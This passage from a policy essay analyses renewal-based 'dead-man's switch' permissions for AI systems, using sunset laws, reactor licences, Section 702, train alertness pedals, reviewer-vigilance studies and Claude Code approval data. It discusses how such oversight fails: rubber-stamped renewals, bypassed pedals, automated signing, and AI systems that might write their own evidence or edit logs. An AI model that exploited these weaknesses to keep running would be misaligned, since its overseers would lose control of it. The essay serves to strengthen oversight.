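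Regulators can also relax the requirement to apply early. Pacific Gas and Electric had withdrawn its renewal application for the Diablo Canyon plant in California and planned to close the plant, but the state then asked for it to stay open. It was too late to apply five years before the license's expiration date, so in 2023 the NRC exempted the company from that deadline. Unit 1's license passed its expiration date in November 2024, and the reactor kept running.

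The pending-application rule would probably also apply to a federal license to run an AI system unless Congress wrote an exception. A company would then need only to file a complete application at each renewal, and its system could keep running until the agency decided. For the license to work as a dead-man's switch, the law would have to exclude the rule or at least cap the extra time.

The EU's pesticide law has a similar effect through a different mechanism. A first approval of an active substance lasts up to ten years. If the review of a renewal application is late for reasons beyond the applicant's control, the European Commission must postpone the approval's end date long enough to finish the review.

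EU approval of glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, began in July 2002 and was due to end in mid-2012. The Commission moved the end date to the end of 2015, then to June 2016, and then to December 2017, while scientific agencies disagreed about whether glyphosate causes cancer. It then renewed the approval for five years, extended it by another year when the next review ran late, and in November 2023 renewed it for ten years after the member states failed to reach a majority for or against. Extensions covered about six and a half of the 21 years between the first approval and the 2023 renewal.

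The extensions can also keep a substance on sale that the EU later rejects. Approval of chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that may harm children's brain development, was originally due to end in 2016. The EU extended it three times before refusing to renew it in January 2020. In February 2025, the EU's General Court ruled in cases on glyphosate and other substances that the Commission cannot grant such extensions automatically. It has to check whether the applicant helped cause the delay.

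Officials sometimes ignore an end date even when no rule allows it. A senior official must authorize each US federal agency computer system in writing, and traditionally had to renew that authorization at least every three years. In 2014, the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, found that 11 of the 21 systems due for reauthorization that year were running without a valid authorization. He recommended that the agency consider shutting them down. The agency kept them running, and in April 2015 its chief information officer extended all the expired authorizations at once, along with others due to expire by September 2016.

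Two months later the agency disclosed that hackers had stolen the personnel records of about four million people. Nobody has shown that timely reviews would have prevented the theft, but the episode shows how an organization treats an end date when nothing shuts the system down and people depend on it. An executive deciding whether to renew permission for an AI system that brought in most of the company's revenue would be in much the same position.

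### Sunsets that took effect

Texas has one of the oldest programs for closing government agencies by default. A 1977 law sets an end date for most state agencies, usually every 12 years. Before that date, the staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission, whose members are mostly legislators, review the agency and ask whether the state still needs it. The agency closes, after a year to wind up its affairs, unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it.

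By the commission's count, Texas has abolished about 40 agencies since the program began, and merged about 50 others or moved their work elsewhere. The legislature continues most agencies but usually changes them, and it has adopted around 80 percent of the changes the commission has recommended since 2001. Refusal is far more common for these agencies than for emergencies or reactors, perhaps partly because the people who decide don't run the agencies. Closing a small board also does the public little harm, whereas shutting down a power plant or an AI service that hospitals use could do a great deal.

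Under the program, lawmakers have twice failed to renew agencies that almost nobody wanted to close. In 2017 the legislature adjourned without passing a bill to continue the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, and four other boards. The lieutenant governor had held the bill back to gain leverage for unrelated bills on bathrooms and property taxes. The governor called a special session, and the legislature quickly extended the boards. Two years later lawmakers failed to agree on a bill to continue the board that licenses plumbers. The board would have closed by default, but the governor kept it open with an executive order, citing his emergency powers after Hurricane Harvey.

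Some laws with sunset clauses have expired. In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. Congress did not renew the ban, so in September 2004 companies could legally make and sell the weapons again.

Here the failure to renew removed a restriction, the opposite of what a dead-man's switch should do. This also happened in July 2023, when Congress let the federal program protecting chemical plants from terrorists expire and inspectors lost their power to enforce it. Sunset clauses are popular in technology law because lawmakers expect the rules to go out of date. But if an AI safety law expires while the AI systems it governs keep running, failing to renew it is the least safe outcome.

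### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a closer example of a permission that powerful people want to keep. It lets US intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, with help from American communications companies. Messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners end up in the same databases. Congress passed the law in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 renewal was for only two years and added new limits on FBI searches.

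Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act was due to expire on April 20, 2026. Republicans who wanted agencies to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages helped defeat a five-year extension and an 18-month one. Congress instead passed two short extensions that left the dispute over warrants unsettled. The first moved the date to April 30, as Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reported, and the second, passed only hours before that deadline, added 45 days. The House approved the second by 261 to 111, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026).

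The third attempt failed on June 11, when the House did not pass another short extension and left for a recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Democrats had opposed an extension since President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). Section 702 then expired for the first time.

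Collection under Section 702 continued after the law lapsed. A special court approves the program's procedures a year at a time, and the approval it gave in March 2026 lasts until March 17, 2027. In November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not caused a substantial decline in the communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a quick renewal, because companies might refuse to cooperate without a law to support the requests.

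The program therefore has two clocks, but unlike in the two-clock arrangement for AI, the shorter one can keep running after the longer one ends. The court's approval remains in force for nine months after the law it rested on expired.

The court's own annual renewal did include a review. According to *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*, a summary of a WIRED report, the court objected in March to search filters that let analysts pull up Americans' messages without the approvals and records that the law requires, but it still approved another year of surveillance. The ruling is still secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the court required any changes in return.

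Many of the lawmakers who blocked renewal agree that the program is useful, so the June lapse should not be counted as a refusal on the merits. Some wanted warrants and others objected to a nominee. The Senate had earlier rejected a three-year House version to which Republicans had attached a ban on a government digital currency. The end date gave the critics bargaining power. The House version required FBI lawyers to approve searches about Americans and set criminal penalties for deliberate misuse, and the government would have had less reason to accept these terms if the law had been permanent.

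Supporters of renewal have since looked for a way to make it harder to refuse. Senator Mark Warner said in November that the only way to renew the law this year was to attach it to a larger bill. Civil liberties groups object that putting it in the annual defense bill would deny lawmakers a separate vote, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. A company could similarly ask an authorizer to sign one renewal covering both a doubtful AI system and a harmless one that a hospital needs.

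### Patents, where silence is cheap

The owner of a US patent must pay fees 3.5, 7.5 and 11.5 years after the patent is granted. If a fee isn't paid, the patent expires six months after that fee was due. Each fee is higher than the one before, and the third is more than $8,000 for a large company. Roughly one patent in seven expires because the first fee isn't paid, and about half never reach their full term of 20 years from the filing date.

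Patents often lapse even though nobody reviews them at renewal. The owner has to pay to keep a patent, knows better than anyone whether it still earns money, and can let it lapse by doing nothing. A president, by contrast, can keep broad emergency powers by issuing one notice, so hardly any emergencies lapse.

A fee would not necessarily make AI renewals more meaningful. A patent fee tests whether the patent is worth something to its owner, but a very profitable AI system can still be dangerous. A fee would end permission for abandoned systems, which is useful because they are often badly secured, but it would do little about a system that brings in billions of dollars a year.

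### How to read a refusal rate

A regulator that approves nearly everything may be rubber-stamping, or it may be so strict that people with weak cases don't apply. If 20 of 100 AI systems were unsafe, a strict authorizer would refuse all 20 and a lax one would refuse only two.

| | Strict authorizer | Lax authorizer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems at the start | 20 | 20 |
| Made safe before applying | 10 | 0 |
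| Withdrawn by the company | 8 | 0 |
| Applications | 92 | 100 |
| Refusals | 2 | 2 |
| Refusal rate | 2.2% | 2% |
| Unsafe systems renewed | 0 | 18 |

Companies facing the strict authorizer expect to be refused, so most fix or withdraw their unsafe systems. The two authorizers' refusal rates are almost identical, although the strict one lets no unsafe systems run and the other lets 18. In Henry and Ottaviani's model of drug approval, a company facing a harder target also gives up sooner, so it is never counted among the refusals.

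Withdrawals are therefore part of the evidence. In the early 1990s the industry chose Yankee Rowe, a small reactor in Massachusetts, as a test case for renewal. Preparing for it raised questions about whether radiation had made the reactor vessel brittle, and the owner closed the plant in 1992. No refusal was recorded, but the prospect of a review helped close the plant. Crystal River 3 in Florida also dropped out of the process, after its concrete containment building cracked during repairs. Other withdrawals are weaker evidence about safety. Diablo Canyon's was part of a deal about California's energy supply, and the company later reapplied for the same reactors. An authorizer who wants an informative record has to write down why each applicant withdrew.

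Changes required for renewal are better evidence of real scrutiny than refusals, because they are more common and harder to dismiss as a formality. When the NRC renewed the license of Oyster Creek in New Jersey in 2009, it required the owner to keep measuring a steel containment shell that had corroded. Reviews of Texas agencies usually result in new rules for them. The yearly notices that renew national emergencies impose no conditions on the president. But a required change counts only if the holder would not have made it anyway, and an authorizer can ask for something small just to look thorough.

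A written review can show whether anyone examined the evidence. In 2007 the NRC's inspector general reported that the staff's reviews of renewal applications often repeated the applicant's text almost word for word. He considered the renewal process comprehensive overall and did not conclude that the staff had skipped the work, but a reader could not tell from the reports what they had checked for themselves. The renewals of the Iran emergency have a similar problem, since the stated reason has barely changed in decades.

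What happens after renewal also helps show how strict reviewers are, because strict reviewers should rarely renew a system that turns out to have problems that were visible in the file. Of the 96 reactors with renewed licenses, 11 have shut down permanently, mostly because they lost money or their owners settled a dispute. These closures don't suggest that the NRC approved unsafe reactors, but serious accidents are so rare that 96 reactors could hardly reveal a modest increase in the risk.

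A short run of approvals is weak evidence of how often an authorizer would refuse. An authorizer with a 3 percent chance of refusing each application, independently of the others, would still approve 96 in a row about 5 percent of the time. AI systems would provide even fewer independent decisions, because a year of weekly renewals for one system would rest on much the same evidence and count as little more than one decision.

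On this evidence, renewals of emergencies look like rubber-stamping. Emergencies continue about 95 percent of the time, without conditions, fresh reasons or an independent reviewer, and the person who renews them benefits from doing so. The reactor record is harder to interpret. Owners have withdrawn applications and the NRC has imposed conditions, both of which suggest real scrutiny. But the agency has never refused an owner who completed the process, and its own inspector general could not always find evidence of that scrutiny in its reports.

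## How routine approval becomes automatic

Records of expiring laws and licenses show what authorizers decided but not how much attention they paid. Researchers have studied this kind of attention for decades on railways, where a driver working alone may have to confirm more than a hundred times an hour that he is fit to continue.

### The Sifa pedal

German trains have a device called the Sifa (*Sicherheitsfahrschaltung*, or "safety driving circuit"). The driver holds down a pedal or button and must briefly release it at least every 30 seconds. If he doesn't, a lamp lights at 30 seconds, a horn sounds at 32.5, and the train brakes at 35. Letting go for more than five seconds also stops the train. The periodic release is required because a dead driver's foot could keep the pedal pressed.

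The German Federal Railway treated correct use of the Sifa as a guarantee that a driver was alert. Peter, Fuchs and colleagues (1983) tested that assumption in *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit*. They first interviewed about 50 drivers, who said that deep sleep at the controls was rare but drowsiness fairly common. Some described drivers who snored or whose heads dropped, but who still worked the pedal a few times before the horn first sounded. All the drivers interviewed said that operating the pedal became instinctive within days and "second nature" within months. Most drivers pressed it every 10 to 20 seconds, well before the lamp would have lit.

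Emergency stops by the Sifa were extremely rare. Drivers said most happened during slow driving and switching, when other tasks drew their attention from the pedal. The device therefore seems to have stopped busy drivers more often than sleepy ones.

The researchers then put people in a dark, silent room for 160 minutes with a real Sifa pedal and recorded their brain waves. One person's recordings showed long stretches of very low alertness, down to light sleep, but the person never went 20 seconds without pressing the pedal and never received a warning. People woke briefly just before each press and then dozed off again, rather than pressing in their sleep.

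Peter and colleagues warn against general conclusions because they were describing sample recordings and had not yet measured how often this happens. Their subjects also had their eyes closed and were not driving a train. But in related experiments, people drove cars at night on monotonous roads with a simulated Sifa, and even those with no training operated it satisfactorily while their driving got markedly worse.

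Alertness devices may still help keep people awake. In another study, 30 train drivers made a simulated night trip, and the drivers fell asleep six times with the alertness system off and never with it on. An hourly heartbeat signal for an AI system might likewise keep an operator at her desk, but each signal would show only that she was awake enough to send it.

### The pedal at Waterfall

The commuter train that overturned near Waterfall in January 2003 had a simpler pedal, with no timer. The driver had to keep it in a middle position with his feet or hold a twisted handle instead. Too much or too little pressure on the pedal would cut the power and apply the emergency brake. The driver probably became incapacitated soon after leaving the station, with the power fully on. The train reached about 117 kilometers an hour on a curve with a limit of 60. He and six of the 47 passengers died.

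Investigators tested the pedal afterward and found it in working order. The problem was how little force kept it set, according to the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation*. Setting the pedal took a force equal to the weight of 8.5 to 10 kilograms, but the force could then fall to between 4 and 5.5 kilograms before the brakes came on. The investigators had police volunteers of the driver's height and weight, about 118 kilograms, pretend to be unconscious in a simulator. Anyone heavier than 110 kilograms could hold the pedal in position with the weight of their legs alone.

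The railway had known since the trains entered service in 1988 that a driver's legs could hold the pedal in place, because one of its instructors had reported that the weight of his own legs would do so. In 1991 the manufacturer conceded that this was possible in theory for a driver who weighed more than 115 kilograms. The investigators found no evidence that anybody improved the pedal's safety function in the 12 years before the accident. Drivers tested the pedal every day and engineers inspected it every 90 days, but the engineers only pressed it until an indicator lit up, and nobody checked whether a limp leg would release it.

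Some drivers also defeated the pedal on purpose, by wedging the stick of a signal flag between it and the desk. The investigators checked a random sample of 29 cars for the wear marks this leaves and found them in every one, although maintenance staff may have made some of them. In eight cars, someone had applied a gum-like substance that would help a stick to grip. A script that signs an AI system's renewal every Monday would defeat a dead-man's switch in the same way.

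A study for the special commission on the Waterfall accident concluded that a timer like the Sifa's, of the type already fitted to some other trains in the state, would have slowed the train enough to keep it upright. The NSW Ministry of Transport adds that a train could sometimes reach a dangerous speed before even the shortest of these timers ran out, so a timer can't replace the pedal.

The railway also counted on the guard at the other end of the train to stop it in an emergency. But it had not trained guards to recognize a speeding train, and some junior guards were reluctant to challenge drivers. Requiring two signatures to renew an AI system's permission to run would add little protection if one signer deferred to the other in the same way.

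### Four reasons reviewers miss problems

Pressing a pedal takes no judgment, but people who have to examine each case can also stop noticing problems. Experiments have found at least four causes.

Attention falls during a long watch. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed signals. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small jumps, once a second. Twelve times every half hour, at irregular intervals, it made a double jump, and they had to press a key. In a two-hour session, people missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26 to 28 percent in each later half hour. This decline matters for someone who clears hundreds of approvals in one sitting, but much less for someone who signs one renewal a week.

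People also miss problems more often when problems are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with a simplified version of airport baggage screening, in which people looked for tools among pictures of overlapping objects. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. People who rarely found a tool gave up searching sooner, even though the tools were no harder to see.

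Some psychologists doubted that the searchers had failed to see the tools. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, and most of the effect disappeared, which suggests that many of the misses were hasty key presses. But professionals show a similar pattern in their own work. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped breast X-rays with known cancers into the normal workload of a hospital, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers, compared with 12 percent of the same cancers in a session where half of the X-rays showed cancer.

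Overreliance on a computer's advice is a different problem, because even an alert reviewer may not check it. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft, some of them with a computer that pointed out events needing a response. The computer was usually right but missed a few events. Students without it responded to 97 percent of the events it missed, and students with it responded to 59 percent. When the computer recommended a wrong action, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although their reliable instruments contradicted it.

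Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting wrong suggestions. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays after seeing a suggestion that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group rated 82 percent of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. The least experienced group rated 80 and 20 percent correctly.

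In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while a computer monitored the engines for faults. If the computer was consistently reliable or consistently unreliable, people caught only about a third of the faults it missed. If its reliability kept changing, they caught about 82 percent. When people had only the engines to watch, they caught nearly all the faults, however reliable the computer was. The same person might therefore trust a computer too much when busy, even if they check it properly when they have less to do.

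Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory when they studied 112 primary care clinicians whose software reminded them about tests and treatments. The clinicians became about 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit.

For an authorizer who makes one decision a week, the biggest problems would probably be that bad renewals are rare and that she relies too much on automated evidence. If one renewal in a hundred deserved refusal, she would see a bad one about every two years. Unlike the people in the baggage experiment, she might never learn that she had approved it. Much of the evidence she reviews would also come from automated tests and summaries, some of which the AI system itself might have written.

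### Approving the work of AI agents

Many people already routinely approve actions by AI systems. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93 percent and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference between the two figures.

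Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are not simply agreeable. Plans come up less often than commands, and users may care more about the direction of a project than about one step in it. But plans may also be wrong more often, so the higher rejection rate for plans doesn't prove that users read command prompts carelessly.

About 62 percent of users have also avoided the prompts at some point, either by switching off permission checks or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off. Like the flagstick, these settings bypass the safeguard, but here the software offers them as an option.

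Anthropic also ran an experiment to test whether people would approve a dangerous command, which the approval rate can't measure. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do programming work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

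Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. An automated checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, so most of them were recognizable as dangerous. The testers and the checker together would have let 110 through. Testers who had seen few prompts refused about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for those who had already answered 50 or more. That decline resembles the one Mackworth found, but it starts from a much lower level.

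The experiment is a limited guide to how authorizers behave. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and each saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic published the result while announcing that the automated checker would replace most prompts by default, so it had a reason to want manual review to look weak. The company still recommends that people check high-stakes changes themselves. An authorizer who spends an afternoon reading a file is doing something quite different from a programmer who clicks through a prompt in a second or two, so the result applies more directly to a heartbeat, or to a renewal that has become little more than one.

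In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they are added. Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

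The usual warning signs hardly moved. The share of pull requests that developers merged into the program went from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share that reversed an earlier change did not rise. But the review behind those figures had changed a great deal:

| Pull requests at the company | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
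| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

Each reviewer's load had doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for real scrutiny, which did not grow with their load.

A reviewer who approves without commenting may still have read the code carefully, and some evidence suggests that approval has not become automatic. At the same company, pull requests labeled as AI-written drew about 9 percent more human comments than comparable ones after the goal was set, and took about 20 percent longer to merge once a person had begun reviewing them. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five coding agents it covers received more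 comments on average than those from people, although developers merged the agents' work faster.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a decline in code review comments across projects at 224 organizations. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36 percent as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on pull requests with detectable AI use, and 46 percent as many on the others. Formal reviews of the others remained as common as before, with about 80 percent still reviewed by another person. Some of that code may also have been AI-written, since the detection methods miss some cases.

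Neither the approval rate for Claude Code prompts nor the flat figures at He's company show how many bad cases got through. Most prompts probably ask for approval of harmless commands that anyone would approve. Reversals record only the faults that somebody noticed and undid, and He and colleagues say that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people no longer caught, or the comments that disappeared may never have caught many faults.

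### The share of bad cases caught

A careful reviewer approves nearly everything when nearly everything deserves it. Let *b* be the share of cases that are bad, *q* the share of bad cases that the reviewer refuses, and *w* the share of good cases that she wrongly refuses. The approval rate is then

1 − *bq* − (1 − *b*)*w*.

If *b* is 1 percent, raising *q* from zero to one lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point. A small change in the number of wrongful refusals could easily hide this difference. The next table shows two reviewers who each decide 10,000 cases, of which 100 are bad.

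| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad cases refused | 90 | 10 |
| Good cases refused | 210 | 290 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Bad cases approved | 10 | 90 |
| *q* | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Both reviewers match the approval rate for Claude Code prompts, but the careless one approves nine times as many bad cases. Someone who refused 3 percent of cases at random, without reading any, would also have a 97 percent approval rate, with a *q* of 0.03.

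The approval rate can rule out a high *q* only if bad cases are known to be common. Refusals of bad cases can't outnumber all refusals, so *q* is at most the refusal rate divided by *b*. If 10 percent of prompts were dangerous, a 3 percent refusal rate would mean that users caught at most 30 percent of the dangerous ones. If only 1 percent were dangerous, users could have caught all of them with the same refusal rate.

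Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, explains how *q* can fall. Each case gives the reviewer an impression of how bad it looks, which the theory treats as a number. For good cases the number varies around 0 and for bad ones around a higher value, *d*′ (read "d-prime"), with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The reviewer refuses when the number exceeds her threshold *t*. If Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, then

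*w* = 1 − Φ(*t*) and *q* = 1 − Φ(*t* − *d*′).

So *q* falls if she gets worse at telling good cases from bad ones, which lowers *d*′, or if she demands stronger evidence before refusing, which raises *t*. In the example, the careful reviewer has a *d*′ of about 3.3 and the careless one about 0.6.

The threshold can rise without any loss of attention. Let C again be the cost of stopping something safe, and H the cost of letting something unsafe run. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is

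*t* = *d*′/2 + ln[(1 − *b*)C / (*b*H)] / *d*′.

A fully alert reviewer with a *d*′ of 3 who considers wrong approvals and wrong refusals equally bad should refuse 93 percent of bad cases if half of all cases are bad, 78 percent if a tenth are, and 49 percent if one in a hundred is. She misses a larger share of bad cases as they become rarer, much as in the baggage experiment, although she is as alert as before and is still making the best decisions given how she weighs the two mistakes. Part of the rare-target effect may therefore come from people responding sensibly to rarity but not giving missed targets enough weight.

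When one case in a hundred is bad, the weight she gives to a missed bad case makes a large difference:

| Cost of approving a bad case, compared with refusing a good one | Approval rate | *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 99.4% | 49% |
| 9 times as high | 98.2% | 76% |
| 99 times as high | 92.5% | 93% |

Even the strictest of these thresholds leads her to approve more than nine cases in ten. An attentive person could approve 93 or 97 percent of cases. She could produce the 13.6 percent that Anthropic's testers achieved only if she lost her ability to spot bad cases or cared very little about them.

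The announcement doesn't give the testers' refusal rate for harmless commands. If it was 3 percent, in line with users' overall refusal rate, their *d*′ would be about 0.8. They would then have been between four and five times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one, which is better than blind approval but much closer to it than to real examination.

### How long a bad system keeps running

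For a dead-man's switch, *q* determines how long a system that has become dangerous goes on running while people keep signing. Suppose it becomes dangerous just after a renewal, and the authorizer has the same chance *q* of refusing at each later one. On average she refuses at the 1/*q*-th renewal, so the system runs for

T/*q* + G,

where T is the renewal period and G the grace period. With weekly renewals and one day of grace, that is about 9 days if *q* is 0.9 and 71 days if it is 0.1. An authorizer who did no better than Anthropic's testers would take about 52 days. If *q* is zero, the system never stops, however short the renewal period, and default-off no longer makes a persuader's task any harder.

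The formula assumes the renewals are independent. They probably aren't, so the average will be longer. A visible incident could shorten it, but then the incident, not the renewal, would have alerted people.

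## Ways to keep renewal a real decision

The 52-day estimate for an inattentive authorizer assumed the worst timing, with the system becoming dangerous just after a renewal. If the fault is equally likely to appear at any moment, the next renewal comes half a period later on average. The authorizer needs 1/*q* renewals on average to catch it, so the expected delay is

T/2 + (1/*q* − 1)T = T(1/*q* − 1/2),

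plus any grace period. Factories use the same formula. Ho (2023), in *Shewhart control chart*, a set of lecture slides on quality control, gives it as the average time between a production process going wrong and a periodic sample revealing it.

| Renewal period | *q* | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.9 | 4.3 days |
| 7 days | 0.3 | 19.8 days |
| 30 days | 0.9 | 18.3 days |
| 30 days | 0.3 | 85 days |

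Weekly renewal is far better than monthly if the authorizer is equally careful each time. But if reviewing a file every week wears down her attention and *q* falls from 0.9 to 0.3, a bad system runs slightly longer than it would under monthly renewal. The two schedules break even at a weekly *q* of about 0.32.

More frequent reviews also produce more wrongful refusals. In Ho's example, halving the time between samples doubles the rate of false alarms, from one every 370 hours to one every 185. An authorizer who wrongly refuses 3 percent of good files would interrupt a safe system about once every three years with monthly renewal and about three times every two years with weekly renewal.

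Whether attention falls this much depends on the work. Suppose an authorizer has three hours a week for reviews, which she can use weekly or save for a twelve-hour review every four weeks. If each three hours has an even chance of finding the fault, the weekly reviews have a *q* of 0.5 and an expected delay of 10.5 days, while the four-weekly reviews have a *q* of 0.94 and an expected delay of 16 days. Suppose instead that she needs all twelve hours to understand the system, so a three-hour review has a 25% chance of finding the fault and a twelve-hour review always finds it. The expected delay is then 24.5 days with weekly reviews and 14 days with four-weekly ones. Reading a sample of logs is like the first case. Judging whether the whole system is still acceptable is probably closer to the second, because she has to work out what has changed before she can find anything wrong with it.

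The formula also overrates frequent, careless reviews, because someone who misses a fault on Monday will probably miss it on Tuesday for the same reason. It implies that a daily review with a *q* of just over 0.05 would match a careful monthly one.

### Two clocks

The two-clock arrangement, a frequent heartbeat inside a longer signed permission, avoids this tradeoff if the longer permission requires a substantive review.

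The heartbeat and the review limit different dangers. A daily heartbeat with four hours of grace stops an abandoned or hijacked system within 28 hours, even if the reviews are poor. The review limits how long a bad system can run while people are still there to approve it. Sending the heartbeat out of habit does little harm, as long as a person sends it, because it requires no judgment. The daily prompt should therefore ask only whether the person is present and willing to continue. If it asked whether the system was safe, the person would get used to answering yes without checking, and the company could cite 365 such answers as evidence of safety.

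Neither clock replaces an emergency stop. OpenAI is trying to make its own emergency stop work without waiting for a human to react. It told Axios that it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

### Cases that ought to be refused

The direct way to learn *q* is to mix planted bad cases in with the real ones and count how many the authorizer refuses. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, which many countries require, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports something suspicious, the machine immediately shows whether the threat was an added picture. If it was, she examines the bag again without it.

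The best evidence that the scores reflect how well screeners find real threats comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, which analyzed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The study compared the scores with results from covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79 percent of these tests, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50 percent higher odds of finding it. Screeners detected planted images more often than real items, so someone who catches 90 percent of planted threats probably catches a smaller share of real ones.

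Planting cases may also improve attention by making bad cases more common. The alert reviewer in the signal detection example should refuse 49 percent of bad cases when one case in a hundred is bad, but 90 percent if planted cases raise that share to a third. She would also refuse about 4 percent of good cases, up from about 0.1 percent. Airports hope for this gain, but the study by Buser and colleagues had no group of screeners working without planted images, so it can't show whether the gain happens.

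Planted cases stop working if reviewers recognize them as fakes. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested 83 professional screeners on 600 airport X-ray images. About one planted image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything around it. Badly aligned threats were easier to spot, but removing this flaw would raise the airport's estimated miss rate only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent.

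A fake renewal file would be much harder to make than a fake X-ray because its logs, test results and incident reports would have to agree with one another. An authorizer who knows the system might recognize a fake from a mismatch that had nothing to do with danger. Reusing fake files could also make scores harder to interpret. Buser and colleagues found that scores at the airport they studied rose over four years, but they couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had seen the same images before.

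Government investigators have planted cases in licensing, which is closer to an AI authorizer's work than baggage screening is. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the name of a company that existed only on paper. Within four weeks, the NRC granted the company a license for machines containing radioactive material (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney 2007, *Nuclear Security*). An examiner had asked the company to certify that the machines would return to its office between jobs, and the investigators faxed the certification although they had no office. They withdrew a second application, to a state regulator, when its examiner said she would visit.

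The NRC suspended its licensing program when it heard the result and later told its examiners to visit all unknown applicants. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes a second test, in which investigators set up three more fictitious companies, each in rented but empty premises. Officials who visited two of them asked enough questions to refuse a license, but the third official accepted the investigators' assurances. Three cases are too few to estimate *q*, but they showed which step was weak.

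Investigators have also tested renewals using fictitious applicants. In 2014, 11 of 12 who applied by phone or online to the federal health insurance marketplace got subsidized coverage, according to GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2015). The marketplace automatically re-enrolled all 11 for the following year. It later ended coverage for six over missing documents, but the investigators got five reinstated. Ten years after the first test, they tried again with 20 fictitious applicants, and 18 still had coverage in September 2025, according to GAO's *Patient Protection And Affordable Care Act* (2025). GAO warns that neither result can be generalized to all applicants. Still, the similar outcomes suggest that exposing a weak check isn't enough to get it fixed.

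### Fresh evidence and written reasons

The marketplace re-enrolled invented people because renewal didn't depend on anything new. A dead-man's switch requires the applicant to obtain a signature, but it doesn't specify what the signature must be based on. A stricter rule would let permission lapse unless the applicant supplied evidence gathered since the last renewal, and would treat a gap in that evidence as a reason to refuse.

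The NRC cases show why an applicant's assurances are not enough. The authorizer should choose some of the evidence herself, such as 300 sessions picked at random from the system's logs since the last renewal. If the system misbehaved in 1 percent of its sessions, her sample has a 95 percent chance of including at least one bad session. If it misbehaved in one session in a thousand, the chance is only 26 percent. She also has to recognize a bad session if the sample includes one. The company must not choose the sample, and the AI system must not be able to edit the logs.

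Old tests can also give misleading evidence. A developer who knows what next quarter's test contains can train the system to pass it, much as screeners may have learned the airport's stock of images. The authorizer therefore needs a supply of new tests, and keeping up that supply is harder than requiring it.

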